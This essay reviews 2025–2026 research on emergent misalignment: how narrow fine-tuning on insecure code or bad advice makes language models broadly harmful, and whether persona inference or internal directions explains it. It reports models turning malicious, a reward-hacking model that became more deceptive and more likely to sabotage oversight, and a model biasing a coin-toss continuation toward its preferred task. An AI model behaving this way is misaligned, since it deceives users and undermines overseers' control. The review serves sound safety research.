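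Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and even protect it from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Their model and data differ from OpenAI's, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but a rapid recovery may partly reflect a change in the style of the answers.

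### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues use these findings to support their persona selection model. They propose that a base model learns a distribution over personas, meaning the people, fictional characters and AI systems that its training text describes or quotes. Post-training then acts as evidence about one more character, the Assistant. Each training example raises the probability of personas that would have answered the request that way and lowers that of the others.

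The calculation resembles the earlier one about two writers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful assistant leaves a security hole in 5% of its programs and a malicious one in 80%. Each insecure program multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 0.80/0.05, or 16. If those odds start at one in a million, five insecure programs make them about even. But if the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, both assistants will supply it, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, which matches the result of the teaching control.

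Real training doesn't follow the calculation exactly. With the same invented numbers, one insecure program and one secure program together multiply the odds by 3.4, so a dataset with equal numbers of each should also make the malicious assistant almost certain. Yet Wang and colleagues needed about 75% insecure code before GPT-4o gave harmful answers, although 25% was enough when the training data was bad health advice. Adding a third possibility, a careless but well-meaning programmer, might make the calculation match the results for code. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating.

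They claim less for their own model. They don't claim that the Assistant is a single consistent character, that the network always stays in character, or that it portrays the character well. They also allow that post-training can teach new skills, such as the format for calling a tool. How much the Assistant's traits explain is an open question. They outline views ranging from one in which the network has no aims of its own to one in which it only plays the Assistant for alien purposes, and they don't choose between them.

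The persona selection model claims that a fine-tuned network reuses the representations of characters it learned from its original training text. The toxic persona feature fits this claim. So do the patterns of activity that Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identifies as controlling character traits. Marks and colleagues report that the same patterns are involved whether a trait comes from a prompt or from training. They also warn that features carried over from the original training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is. Reusing a character's representations doesn't require the network to step through the character's thoughts in order.

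They also describe an experiment that counts against treating a finished assistant as a pure predictor of text. A user says that a coin toss will decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets a task it likes or one it dislikes. The model then has to continue the user's message, and a pure predictor should make heads and tails about equally likely. In one version, the model gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The base model showed no such preference on average. The Assistant's traits had evidently affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

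### Why the narrow solution is harder to find

The insecure programs include no questions about marriage, so a network that became malicious only when writing code would have the same training loss as one that became malicious everywhere. This is an example of janus's caveat that many rules can fit the same data, so something other than the loss has to determine which rule training finds.

One possibility is that the general solution takes a smaller change. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* shows how small the change can be. Fine-tuning usually adjusts every number in a network's matrices, the tables that turn one layer's activity into the next. A rank-1 adapter leaves a matrix W fixed and trains only two lists of numbers, a and b. For an input x, the output changes from Wx to

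Wx + s(a · x)b

where s is a fixed scale and a · x is a single number. The adapter can only push activity along the direction b, while a determines how hard it pushes on each input. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. One such adapter was enough to cause broad misalignment.

An adapter trained on bad medical advice would stay narrow only if its a gave almost zero on every question outside medicine. Nothing in the medical examples rewards this. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and others (2026) that compared the narrow and general solutions directly. The general one was much easier to reach by the study's measures of efficiency and stability.

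Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice under several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They wanted a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but caused less harm elsewhere. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested more answers, and no clear case remained. They tested only one model and one dataset in this experiment, and a narrow solution could exist that these schedules didn't reach.

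Training only part of the network gets closer to one. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe answers in one subject and measured unsafe answers in others. They converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On this scale, the rate outside the training subject rose in a straight line with the rate inside it:

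position outside = α + β × position inside

The five models fell close to one line for each pair of subjects. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so the unsafe behaviour spread less only because the model had learned less of it. The slope β for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers on medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose that 16% of a model's do-it-yourself answers are unsafe when 50% of its medical answers are. Raising the medical rate to 84% would then raise the do-it-yourself rate to about 36% with the first slope and about 26% with the second.

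The same bad advice can therefore change a model's behaviour more broadly or more narrowly, depending on which layers learn it. Late layers may have less influence on how the rest of the network represents a situation, and so learn something closer to a local rule about answers. But in models trained to flatter users, flattery spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers the researchers trained.

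### A character or a direction

The picture of separate local rules fails to explain the original result, but the result doesn't establish that the network infers a character. Perhaps networks have an internal direction that makes many kinds of harmful text more likely, and harmful training data pushes activity along it. That would be a small adjustment and wouldn't need any representation of a person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that personas may describe a high-level correlation instead of a mechanism. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues the opposite, reporting that training on an explicit character causes misalignment that is stronger and transfers more widely than misalignment from training on incorrect answers. But its evidence from inside the networks is also correlational.

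The steering and rank-1 adapter results fit both explanations, since an inferred character could itself correspond to a direction. The teaching control also fits both, because a direction for harmful intent might not be involved when a user asks for the insecure code. After Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models sometimes wrote that they had a "bad boy" persona. This hints at an inferred character, but what a model writes about itself may not describe its computation, as when Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59.

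Training on harmless data provides better evidence. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating that the United States had 38 states. Another model learned to reply like the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it behaved like the evil one. A general direction for harm can't explain either result. To produce the second, the network must have connected the replies with a character, and the character with a film and a date.

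One could add a direction for the 19th century and another for each film character, but these would describe the likely source of the text, making the two explanations hard to tell apart. I think directions of this kind most plausibly explain most of the evidence. On this account, the network represents some traits of a writer, and training adjusts them. This is much less than simulating a person, but it is enough for training on insecure code to change the marriage advice a model gives.

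Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether emergent misalignment is like acting a part. They trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, and set each model's scale so that its average false statement scored 0 and its average true one scored 1. After fine-tuning on answers in the style of a historical figure such as Darwin, a large Llama model readily asserted false things that the figure would have believed, but the scores of those statements rose by only 0.05. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised scores by 0.28 for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible. A smaller model trained on insecure code showed the same kind of change.

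The researchers also had the models assert false claims and then challenged them. The Llama model trained to play historical figures stood by its claims 14% of the time, and the misaligned one 56% of the time. The gap remained when character training used as many examples as the bad-advice training. So emergent misalignment is more than a role played by an unchanged assistant. It could still be a change in the character of the Assistant itself, as the persona selection model proposes. A more intensive form of character training, which included the model's descriptions of itself in character, made Llama stand by 62% of its claims and moved its probe scores part of the way toward the misaligned model's. The probes may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds, and the historical and misaligned models were tested on different statements, so the figures don't measure belief on the same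 questions.

### How far the change spreads

Even the misaligned GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most questions, but Betley and colleagues found more harmful answers when they asked for replies formatted like Python code. They also told GPT-4o to be evil, had it generate number sequences, and trained other models on those sequences without the instruction. Those models were most misaligned when a question had the same format as the sequences. If a model applied the same guess about the writer to every prompt, the format wouldn't matter. The persona selection model was proposed after the surprising results it explains. It can accommodate the effect of format because it lets each prompt shift the distribution over characters, but that flexibility also makes it harder to refute.

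The effect also varies between questions, and some of this variation can be predicted before the bad training. Zhang and colleagues report that a network's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in how harmless its later answers were. The measured rates are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and describes the reason the training spreads so broadly to other behaviour as contested.

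Reinforcement learning may weaken the link between a model's behaviour and the writers in its training text. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature became more active. The cheating had partly spread to other behaviour in ways the main test did not detect. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models rewarded for correct answers follow a persona in the prompt less faithfully. When asked to solve mathematics problems as a kindergarten pupil, they tend to give a standard solution.

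Game-playing programs can learn to pursue a goal by reinforcement learning alone, with no human writers to imitate. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more post-training will give language models more opportunity to develop goals that don't come from any persona. They had not noticed their model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training, but this is an impression they did not measure.
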